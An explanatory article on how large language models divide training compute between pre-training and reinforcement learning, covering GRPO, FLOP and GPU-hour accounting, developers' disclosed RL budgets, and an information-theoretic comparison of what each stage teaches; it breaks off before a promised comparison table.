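# Reinforcement learning compute and pre-training compute in large language models: how much each gets and how much each teaches

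## How pre-training and reinforcement learning use compute

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The program writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train such a model in two main stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of a very large body of existing text. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Both stages run on the same kind of chips and draw on the same budget. RL once took a few percent of that budget and now takes far more at some developers.

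### Predicting the next token

Tokens are the pieces of text a model works with, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models and their training records alongside the report *K2-Horizon* (2026). Five of the six use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in the multiplications and additions that turn the text so far into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training changes these numbers. The largest of the six models has 379 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so it uses only about 23.6 billion weights on any one token.

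In pre-training, the model goes through a text and at every position assigns probabilities to what comes next. The text itself supplies the right answer. The loss measures how far off the model was, on average:

loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the T tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 250,624 tokens would have a loss of 12.4, using natural logarithms. One that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.4. After each batch of text, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in this way. The result of this stage is the base model, and its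 loss on text kept out of training is the pre-training loss, the usual measure of how well the stage went. Nobody has to grade the model's guesses, and every token provides its own correction.

### One step of reinforcement learning

RL starts from the base model, often after supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on worked examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero, one of the models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

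Each step began with 32 questions in areas such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each question, or 512 per step. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning and the final answer. The 16 rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later in the run, which lasted 10,400 steps.

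Next a program checked the results. It compared the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the submitted code against test cases, and added a further reward for keeping to a set format. A score from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. For office-style tasks, the K2 Team had another language model inspect the finished files and give a graded mark rather than a simple pass or fail.

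A raw score means little without some idea of how hard the question was, so the procedure compares each rollout with the others on the same question. DeepSeek introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeded, its advantage would be +3.9, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The K2 Team discards such groups, but only after using compute to generate them.

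Last comes the change to the weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the core of it, the policy gradient, as a product of two factors. For one rollout, with the group advantage put in, it comes to

change in weights ∝ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where π is the model (its "policy", in the vocabulary of RL), q is the question, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the tokens that the model wrote. The factor with ∇ in it is the direction in which to move the weights so that token oₜ becomes more likely at that point in the text. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. In words: if a rollout did better than its group, make every token in it more likely, and if it did worse, make every token less likely.

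Plain GRPO therefore weights every token in a rollout by the same number. In a successful rollout of 10,000 tokens, the line that solved the problem gets the same weight as an abandoned detour or a comma. Over many rollouts, useless detours appear in failures as well as successes, so their updates tend to cancel, while the tokens that help are reinforced overall. Plain GRPO relies entirely on this averaging for credit assignment, which is the problem of working out which steps caused the success or failure.

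Developers adjust the recipe. The K2 Team, for example, divides each rollout's contribution by its number of trained tokens, so that a long rollout does not outweigh a short one. It also trains only on tokens that the model wrote, not on tool output, which made up about 84% of a typical rollout when the team trained a model to search the web.

Pre-training and RL update the model in a similar way. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of both supervised fine-tuning and RL as a sum over tokens, with each token's log-probability gradient scaled by a multiplier. In fine-tuning the multiplier is always 1, and the same is true of pre-training because it uses the same loss. Pre-training and RL differ in where the tokens come from. Pre-training text comes from outside the model, so each token can provide new information. In RL the model generates the tokens itself, so the only new information is the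 reward and anything a tool returns.

### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Passing one token forward through a model of N weights uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives this calculation, and the total of 6N FLOP per token is the standard estimate for pre-training. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the weights active on a token. The estimate ignores attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier ones. In the pre-training run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention made up about 2% of the total.

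For RL, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8N per token. Generating the token takes one forward pass (2N), and training on the finished rollout takes a forward and a backward pass (6N). Some recipes also keep a frozen copy of the starting model to stop the trained model from drifting too far from it, and running the rollout through that copy adds another 2N per token.

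Take a model with 30 billion weights and a rollout of 10,000 tokens:

| | FLOP per token | FLOP for the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Generating it | 2N | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training on it | 6N | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | 8N | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The same total compute would be enough to pre-train on about 13,300 tokens, so by this count a token in RL takes only a third more compute than a token in pre-training. A group of 16 such rollouts uses as much compute as pre-training on 213,000 tokens. Pre-training would use that compute to give the model 213,000 corrections, each with its own right answer, instead of the 16 scores it gets from the rollouts.

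The figure of 8N holds when the model processes each token once in generation and then trains on all of them. Agents meet neither condition, because they work through many rounds of tool use. In the experiments of *Divergent Paths* (2026), with an agent of 8 billion weights, generation took 89% of the FLOP and training took 11%. That split implies that the model read or wrote about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on.

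Long rollouts also require a lot of compute for attention, because attention compute per token grows with the length of the text so far. The K2 Team's largest model has 61 layers and 48 attention heads of width 128. If every layer attends to all earlier tokens, its attention compute would equal the whole 2N term at around 31,000 tokens of context. The team's RL runs allowed up to 128,000 tokens. Published compute totals also differ in what they include. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* counts 6N per processed token for its RL runs, with no separate term for generation.

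### Why RL takes longer than its arithmetic suggests

FLOP counts don't measure how long the chips take. During training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of positions at once. A model generating text has to produce each token before it can start on the next, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) describes training as typically limited by computation and generation as limited by memory.

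*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) quantifies this for the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip (GPU). The H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it must do about 295 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy. Generating a single rollout requires only about one operation per byte. The model of 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about three minutes, although the arithmetic alone would take 0.6 seconds.

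The remedy is to generate many rollouts together, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found in *TAILROLL* that with 256 rollouts in progress on one engine, each ran at half the speed of a rollout on its own, so total output was 128 times as high. But each rollout also has its own cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. The chip must read that cache again for every new token, and rollouts can't share these reads. At 128,000 tokens of context, the cache of the K2 Team's largest model would take up about 32 gigabytes per rollout at two bytes per number, so long contexts undo much of the benefit of batching.

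Chips also sit idle while they wait for the slowest rollout. In the simplest setup, training begins only when every rollout in the batch has finished, and lengths vary widely. In one workload that Gholipour and colleagues measured, the median response had 77 tokens, and one in a hundred had more than about 2,660. Generation took 50–76% of each step's time in their runs, and the generating engines stood idle for 17–57% of it. Better scheduling at the start barely helps, because the longest response determines when the batch finishes. A dispatcher given every length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one's time. As rollouts finish, the remaining batch also shrinks, so the chips still working run less efficiently. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, idling and this lower efficiency together wasted 17–40% of GPU time.

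Longer tasks lengthen the wait. In traces reported in *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer responses, each over 40,000 tokens, took up 30–80% of generation time. *QwenGyre* (2026), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba, describes training on software projects where a single rollout can last hours and process nearly a million tokens. GRPO needs every reward in a group before it can compute any advantage, so one slow rollout delays the whole group.

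Many developers now generate rollouts and train on them at the same time. In Meta's system, *LlamaRL* (2025), some GPUs generate continuously while others train, and together with other improvements this made RL on a model of 405 billion weights up to 10.7 times as fast as an older design. However, some rollouts then come from an outdated version of the model. The K2 Team corrects for this by reweighting each token according to how likely the current model would have been to write it, and drops any rollout containing tokens from a version more than five updates old. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that a similar streaming arrangement reached about the same final performance as a batch-by-batch one with less compute. Streaming does not eliminate idle time, though. When Gholipour and colleagues allowed rollouts to be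 up to two versions old, the trainer no longer had to wait, but the idle share of the generating engines rose from 17% to 27%.

FLOP are converted to GPU-hours by dividing by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for RL, though their appendix has 1–10% for RL. The pre-training range looks about right, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* records 21%, but the RL range is much less certain. Going by the middle of these ranges, a FLOP of RL takes about two to seven times as much GPU time as a FLOP of pre-training. RL will therefore look smaller relative to pre-training when the two are compared in FLOP than when they are compared in GPU-hours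 or dollars.

### What "in proportion" could mean

A model can still learn a great deal from a token that takes a lot of compute. Whether RL uses compute well therefore depends on whether learning grows in proportion to compute, and the answer may change with the unit used to measure learning.

What a training stage teaches can be measured in bits of information, benchmark points or useful ability. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL supplies less than one bit per million generated tokens on long pass-or-fail tasks. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he considers benchmark points and finds RL inefficient by this measure too. However, some benchmark points take more compute to gain than others. Khatri and colleagues fitted the pass rate, the fraction of rollouts that succeed, with an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. Such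 a curve flattens near its ceiling, so a point gained there takes far more compute than one gained halfway up. Developers presumably want useful ability from either stage, meaning harder or longer work that the model can finish, but this is the hardest of the three to measure.

RL could be less efficient than pre-training in two ways. It might need a constant multiple of the compute, say ten times as much, to produce the same gain in ability at every scale. On a plot of ability against the logarithm of compute, this would shift the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. Or the multiple might grow as rollouts lengthen and compute budgets increase. Developers could choose to accept a constant multiple and use the extra compute, but a growing one would limit how much ability they could gain from RL.

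## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, and those that have published something reported it in different ways. DeepSeek counted GPU-hours, xAI showed a bar chart, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared post-training with pre-training without giving a number for either. By these accounts, RL has used anywhere from under 4% of the compute used for pre-training to about the same amount or more.

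### Shares of FLOP, GPU-hours and research spending

RL's share of a training run is smaller when measured in FLOP than in GPU-hours, because RL leaves more of the chip idle than pre-training does. Its share of the cost is about the same as its share of GPU-hours, because developers pay for chips by the hour whether or not the arithmetic units are busy.

Suppose a developer uses H100 chips and spends 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and another 10²⁵ on RL. RL then accounts for 50% of the FLOP. At the middle of the utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assumed, pre-training takes about 11 million GPU-hours and RL about 22 million, so RL accounts for 67% of the GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, pre-training would cost $22 million and RL $45 million. With the lower utilisation range for RL in their appendix, RL's share of GPU-hours rises to about 88%.

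The same gap matters when a developer reports that RL "matched" pre-training. If the two took equal GPU-hours, RL did only a seventh to a half as much arithmetic. For this reason, a comment on the LessWrong forum post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* argued that FLOP totals become misleading once RL takes up much of the GPU time.

Both counts cover only the run that produced the released model. A company's research compute also includes experiments, data generation and models it never releases. RL's share of that larger total could be higher or lower than its share of the final run.

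Most disclosures also give the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, whereas the RL share is RL compute divided by the sum of both. The difference is negligible when the percentages are small, but a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has given the most detail. It pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and later used the base model for R1-Zero. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours. All of post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning and RL, took 5,000, or about 0.2% of the pre-training figure. V3 also acquired some of its reasoning by distillation, which means it learned to match the outputs of other models, in this case from DeepSeek's R1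 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours is far too few to include training those models.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 GPUs for a little over eight days. This took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours used to pre-train V3. Training the finished R1, including preparing its fine-tuning data, took about another 46,000 GPU-hours.

R1-Zero's set-up also allows a rough estimate in FLOP. The model generated 5.3 million rollouts during the run. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, that is 53 billion tokens, or 0.36% of the number in pre-training. Each token took about 10N FLOP, including those used by the frozen reference copy, compared with 6N in pre-training. RL therefore used roughly 0.6% as many FLOP as pre-training, excluding attention. If the assumed length is right, the run's size relative to pre-training is six times larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

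OpenAI reported that o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025, used about ten times as much training compute as the earlier o1, and described the increase as a scaling-up of RL. It did not say how either model's RL compute compared with pre-training compute. RL for o3 would have used about 10% of pre-training compute if RL for o1 used 1%, and about 50% if RL for o1 used 5%.

xAI made a stronger statement about Grok 4 in July 2025. The company described running RL at "pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Its launch chart showed about as much compute for RL as for pre-training, and about ten times as much RL as for the reasoning version of Grok 3. That would put Grok 3's RL at around a tenth of pre-training. However, xAI gave no totals, and if its chart counted GPU time, the comparison in FLOP would be much less favourable to RL.

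In December 2025, DeepSeek reported its next figure, a post-training budget for V3.2 of more than 10% of the compute used for pre-training. If that refers to V3's original pre-training, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over two and a half times what R1-Zero used. This was still well short of xAI, which had reported RL on the scale of pre-training five months earlier.

Cursor reported the highest ratio. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, its February 2026 announcement of a coding model, the company wrote that it had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, using the same base model, and that post-training had used more compute than pre-training the base. If nearly all of that post-training compute was RL, then RL for Composer 1 used at least 5% as much compute as pre-training. The ratio is hard to interpret because Cursor did not name the base model or give its size. If a base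 model is small, a company can exceed its pre-training compute with only a few percent of the compute used to pre-train a frontier model.

Cursor built its later models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but doesn't give RL's share of the compute. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate by the training company DataCamp that about 85% of the total compute came from Cursor's own work, which would be about 5.7 times what Moonshot used to train the base model. The estimate is third-hand, and it includes Cursor's continued pre-training on more text as well as RL.

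| Model | Disclosed by the developer | Inferred or estimated by others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Post-training: 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.2% of pre-training | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL: about 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of pre-training | RL about 0.6% of pre-training in FLOP, if rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens |
| Grok 3, reasoning version (2025) | | RL about 10% of pre-training, from the Grok 4 chart |
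| OpenAI o3 (2025) | About 10 times the training compute of o1 | |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL about equal to pre-training, unit not given | RL 14–50% of pre-training in FLOP, if the chart counted GPU time |
| Composer 1 (2025) | | RL at least 5% of pre-training, if post-training for Composer 1.5 was nearly all RL |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Post-training: over 10% of pre-training cost | At least 266,000 GPU-hours, if measured against V3 |
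| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Post-training: over 100% of pre-training, unit not given | |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | | Cursor's own training about 570% of the base's compute, including continued pre-training (Digital Applied) |

These ratios can also change during the life of a base model. Composer 1 and 1.5 share a base but differ twentyfold in RL. In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* on LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov suspects that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are also one base model, released repeatedly with more RL each time, because all three have the same knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If Nesov is right, any estimate of the RL share for "GPT-5" would need to specify the release.

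### Research compute outside the final run

Final training runs take up a small part of what a company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated that they accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies were 22.6% of about $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of about $216 million at Z.ai.

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each company's released models and converted them to dollars, using ranges for utilisation and hourly GPU prices. Because a company pays for research before it releases the result, they compared each spending period with models released one quarter later.

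The percentages are rough. Much of MiniMax's total depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2%, though this is a lower bound because the denominator still includes the research behind those models. Even so, the uncertainty is too small to overturn the main result, that most of the spending at these companies went to something other than final runs.

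Denain and Wu count pre-training and post-training together as the final run, so they give no separate figure for RL. If RL had taken half of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024, it would have come to about 5% of research compute. But the 90% of research compute outside final runs went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, any of which could have involved RL. RL's total share could have been anywhere from about 5% to well over half, depending on how much of that work involved it. The OpenAI figure also comes from a year when the company had only begun to release reasoning models, and the final runs it covers include GPT-4.5, a very large pre-training run.

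RL may need more experimentation than pre-training for each FLOP in the final run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a set of open models, describes how the developers of a 32-billion-weight model ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings. The theory of post-training, and of RL in particular, is less developed than that of pre-training, so they had to find good settings for each base model by trial. Post-training took about nine days. Testing the intermediate versions also used a larger proportion of compute than in pre-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers to benchmark questions. Pre-training still accounted for most of the project's GPU-hours, which would have cost $2.75 million in total at $2 an hour. A figure for the final RL run alone would leave out the trial runs and most of the testing.

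Making tasks for RL also uses compute before the first rollout begins. For Composer 2.5, Cursor gave an agent a working codebase with a large set of tests and had it delete particular features while keeping the rest functional. The model in training then had to rebuild the missing features, and the tests supplied the reward. A developer might count the agent's compute as RL, data or general research, so a figure for RL compute may leave it out.

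AI companies now spend very large sums on compute outside final training runs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes serving customers as well as research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. If the allocation listed RL separately, including its experiments and task generation, the public could see the RL compute that final-run figures leave out.

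### Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that several had used much less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

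The figure matters to regulators because Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside.

It is unclear from this statement whether RL counts towards the limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, paraphrased the limit as the compute for a single training run, and a base model may go through several runs before release. The best evidence that RL is included is *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), in which a LessWrong user linked to a follow-up post by McCandlish and said it clarified that the total covers post-training and RL. This evidence is second-hand but specific, so the limit probably applies to pre-training and RL together.

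Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly by distillation from Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, training Mythos 5 was part of what it took to produce Opus 4.8, and it is unclear from the statement as reported whether Anthropic counted it.

If the statement includes RL compute, it sets an upper limit on RL budgets for most of these models. A model that used just under 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it on RL, would cost about $112 million for pre-training and $225 million for RL under the assumptions in the earlier example. The total, roughly $340 million, is about 3.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. Anthropic's actual chips and prices differ, and RL at the lowest utilisation Denain and Wu considered would cost several times more. Still, the final runs of most Claude models look small compared with the company's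 total spending, which fits the pattern Denain and Wu found elsewhere.

Outside estimates had been higher. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on the price of using them. A model's price suggests roughly how large it is, which in turn suggests how much text a developer would train it on, but each step requires a guess about profit margins, utilisation or the ratio of tokens to weights. After the statement, Nesov revised several of these guesses together. The new estimate has about 450 billion active weights instead of 650 billion, and computing power equal to about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000.

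Part of the discrepancy may come from the number format. Nesov's earlier figure assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. At the same utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit format takes as long as one of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit format, so two estimates that assume the same chips and duration can differ by a factor of two.

The most widely used public estimates of training compute don't show how much went to RL. Our World in Data, a research site, charts estimates from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The notes to its *Notable AI models* define training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, with no adjustment for number format. When a developer publishes no total, Epoch AI may estimate it from the hardware and how the developer used it, and the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. In December 2026, the highest figure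 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest.

Estimates for other companies aren't necessarily too high by the same factor as the estimate for Claude. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, while admitting that it can't see their data. The word "most" in the statement also allows exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as compatible with higher totals for the Mythos and Fable models and probably for Opus 5.5. These models are among Anthropic's strongest, so the statement may well not cover its largest RL budgets.

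A total lower than outsiders estimated also doesn't show how Anthropic divided its compute between pre-training and RL. The RL share is higher than they thought if they overestimated only pre-training, and lower if they overestimated only RL. The pre-training losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 don't show the split either, because loss does not depend on the RL stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). McCandlish also credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so a large jump in ability is weak evidence of a large RL budget.

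### Why growth was cheap at first

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that increasing that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for large gains. At that level, a tenfold increase barely changed the total cost of a model. The table shows how total GPU-hours change when RL grows tenfold and pre-training stays the same.

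| RL relative to pre-training, before and after | Increase in total compute |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 100% | 82% |
| 100% to 1,000% | 450% |

A developer at the top of this table can increase RL compute tenfold with money set aside for contingencies, without building a new data centre or shrinking its next pre-training run. This helps explain how OpenAI could go from o1 to o3 in less than a year. Cursor's twentyfold increase came a few months after Composer 1. If RL started at 5% of the base model's pre-training compute, that increase slightly less than doubled the total, from 1.05 to 2 times the pre-training compute.

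Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, it can't grow much faster than the total compute budget. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If a developer keeps an even split between the two stages and its budget grows at that rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 19 months. Putting all the growth into RL and keeping pre-training compute flat shortens this only to about 14 months, and leaves the developer with an increasingly outdated base model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more the model can learn from each stage.

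Cursor was in an unusual position with Composer 2 and 2.5, because Moonshot had already paid for most of the pre-training. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, so the partners must pay for the pre-training themselves. They are using ten times as much total compute.

Scaling up RL also requires more task material. During training, the Composer models came to solve most of their tasks, and a GRPO-style procedure gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all succeed. Cursor therefore chose and created harder tasks throughout the run. Developers who multiply their RL compute by ten need either many more tasks of suitable difficulty or longer ones, and both increase the cost.

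For these reasons, the rapid growth of RL budgets in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to later years. The comment under *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* drew the same conclusion about abilities. It predicted that trends would change slope once RL reached the scale of pre-training, and that the change would become visible only in 2026 and 2027.

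## How much information one rollout's reward carries

Ord's argument that RL is inefficient rests on a count of bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. More generally, learning that an event of probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits, so an unlikely event provides more than an expected one. The argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* goes as follows:

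1. A token of pre-training text provides at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once training is well under way.
2. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per rollout.
3. Rollouts run from about 10,000 tokens to more than 1,000,000.
4. A token takes about the same compute in RL as in pre-training.
5. RL therefore offers thousands to millions of times less information per unit of compute.

Ord assumes that RL and pre-training use equal compute per token. This is nearly right in FLOP, since RL takes about 8N per token and pre-training 6N, but the gap in GPU time is wider.

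### What a token of text provides

The figure of 16 bits comes from the size of the vocabulary. Picking one token out of GPT-3's 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, and one out of GPT-4's 100,000 takes 16.6. Real text is more predictable than a random string of tokens, so each token carries less information. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone gets about 11 bits from the next token. After training on trillions of tokens, a model that also uses the preceding text gets about 3. Pre-training loss is the same quantity measured in nats instead of bits, so 3 bits is a loss of about 2.1.

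Ord checks the figure against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about 10¹² weights trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At 30 bits per weight, the model could store 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token of text. The close match surprised him, and he guesses that two inefficiencies cancel out, because the model doesn't learn everything the text offers and doesn't pack what it learns perfectly into its weights. The match is probably a coincidence, because the same calculation gives only 0.75 bits per token for the K2 Team's largest model (379 billion weights and 15.1 trillion tokens), or 0.4 if each weight stores 16 bits. Storage capacity is also only an upper limit on what a model has learned.

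A model also probably could not learn all 3 bits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who took Ord's argument further in *bits per sample* (2025), gives the example of a text beginning "Bob's favorite color is". Training cannot make the next word predictable, but the model still gets an update from whichever colour the writer chose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that leaves out such noise, roughly the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls from 3.1 to 3.0 bits over the second half of pre-training. By this measure, each token in that half provides less than 0.1 bits on average. A token late in training may therefore provide a thirtieth of what Ord assumes, although 10,000 such tokens would still provide up to 1,000 bits.

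### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail reward

If a rollout succeeds with probability p, a success provides −log₂ p bits and a failure provides −log₂(1−p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, which information theorists call the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
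| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the model passes 99% of the time provides as little information as one it fails 99% of the time. A rare success can provide far more than 1 bit, but the many uninformative failures bring the average down.

One objection is that the gradient from a rollout contains billions of numbers, which looks like much more than a bit. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with short proofs, explains why the length of the gradient doesn't matter. The model wrote the rollout itself, so only the reward brings new information about the right answer, and multiplying a long vector by the reward adds none. In symbols,

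I(g; S) ≤ H(r | τ) ≤ 1

where I(g; S) is the information that the update g carries about the right answer S, r is the reward and τ is the rollout. For a group of K rollouts on a question with one right answer, the limit is log₂(K+1) bits, because either one of the answers given is right or none is. A group of 16 therefore provides at most 4.1 bits, about a quarter of a bit per rollout. The proof does not cover rollouts that include tool output.

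*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same count and tests one of its consequences. If RL provides so few bits, a small number of weights should be enough to absorb them. LoRA freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards could provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest set of added matrices, with 3 million weights, learned as well as full training did. In supervised fine-tuning, small sets fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. These results are consistent with the ceiling but don't test it closely, because 3 million weights at 16 bits each have room for 48 million bits, 150 times as many as the rewards could provide.

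A graded score could carry more information than a simple pass or fail. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Arithmetic supports his doubt, because a score carries the most information only when all its levels are about equally common. Suppose a coding task has ten tests and is scored by the number passed. If all eleven scores were equally common, each would provide 3.5 bits. But if 60% of rollouts pass no tests, 30% pass all ten, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the nine scores in between, the score provides 1.6 bits on average, compared with 0.9 for pass or fail. Grading errors would reduce this further.

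Partial credit helps most when every rollout fails. In *BOW* (2025), a model reasons about the next word of a text, and the reward is the probability that a frozen second model assigns to the right word after reading that reasoning. This reward can rank two wrong attempts by how far each narrowed down the possibilities, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives both zero. A graded score may carry more than one bit, but probably not much more than two on tasks like the coding example. That is a small change compared with a factor of thousands. Feedback on many separate steps could raise the limit much further.

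### Rollout length and the resulting ratio

Ord had no figures for how long training rollouts are at the leading companies, so he estimated their length from how models behave in use. His lower figure comes from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. His upper figure is a guess based on tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and o3 succeeded on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord supposes about 1 million of those tokens were output.

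Later disclosures make both figures plausible. The K2 Team's limit of 128,000 tokens lies between them. The software rollouts at Alibaba that process nearly a million tokens come close to the upper figure, though much of what an agent processes may be tool output.

The table compares pre-training at 3 bits per token with RL at a full bit per rollout. The last two columns correct for RL's extra compute per token, the first in FLOP and the second in GPU time. A FLOP of RL takes about two to seven times as long as a FLOP of pre-training.

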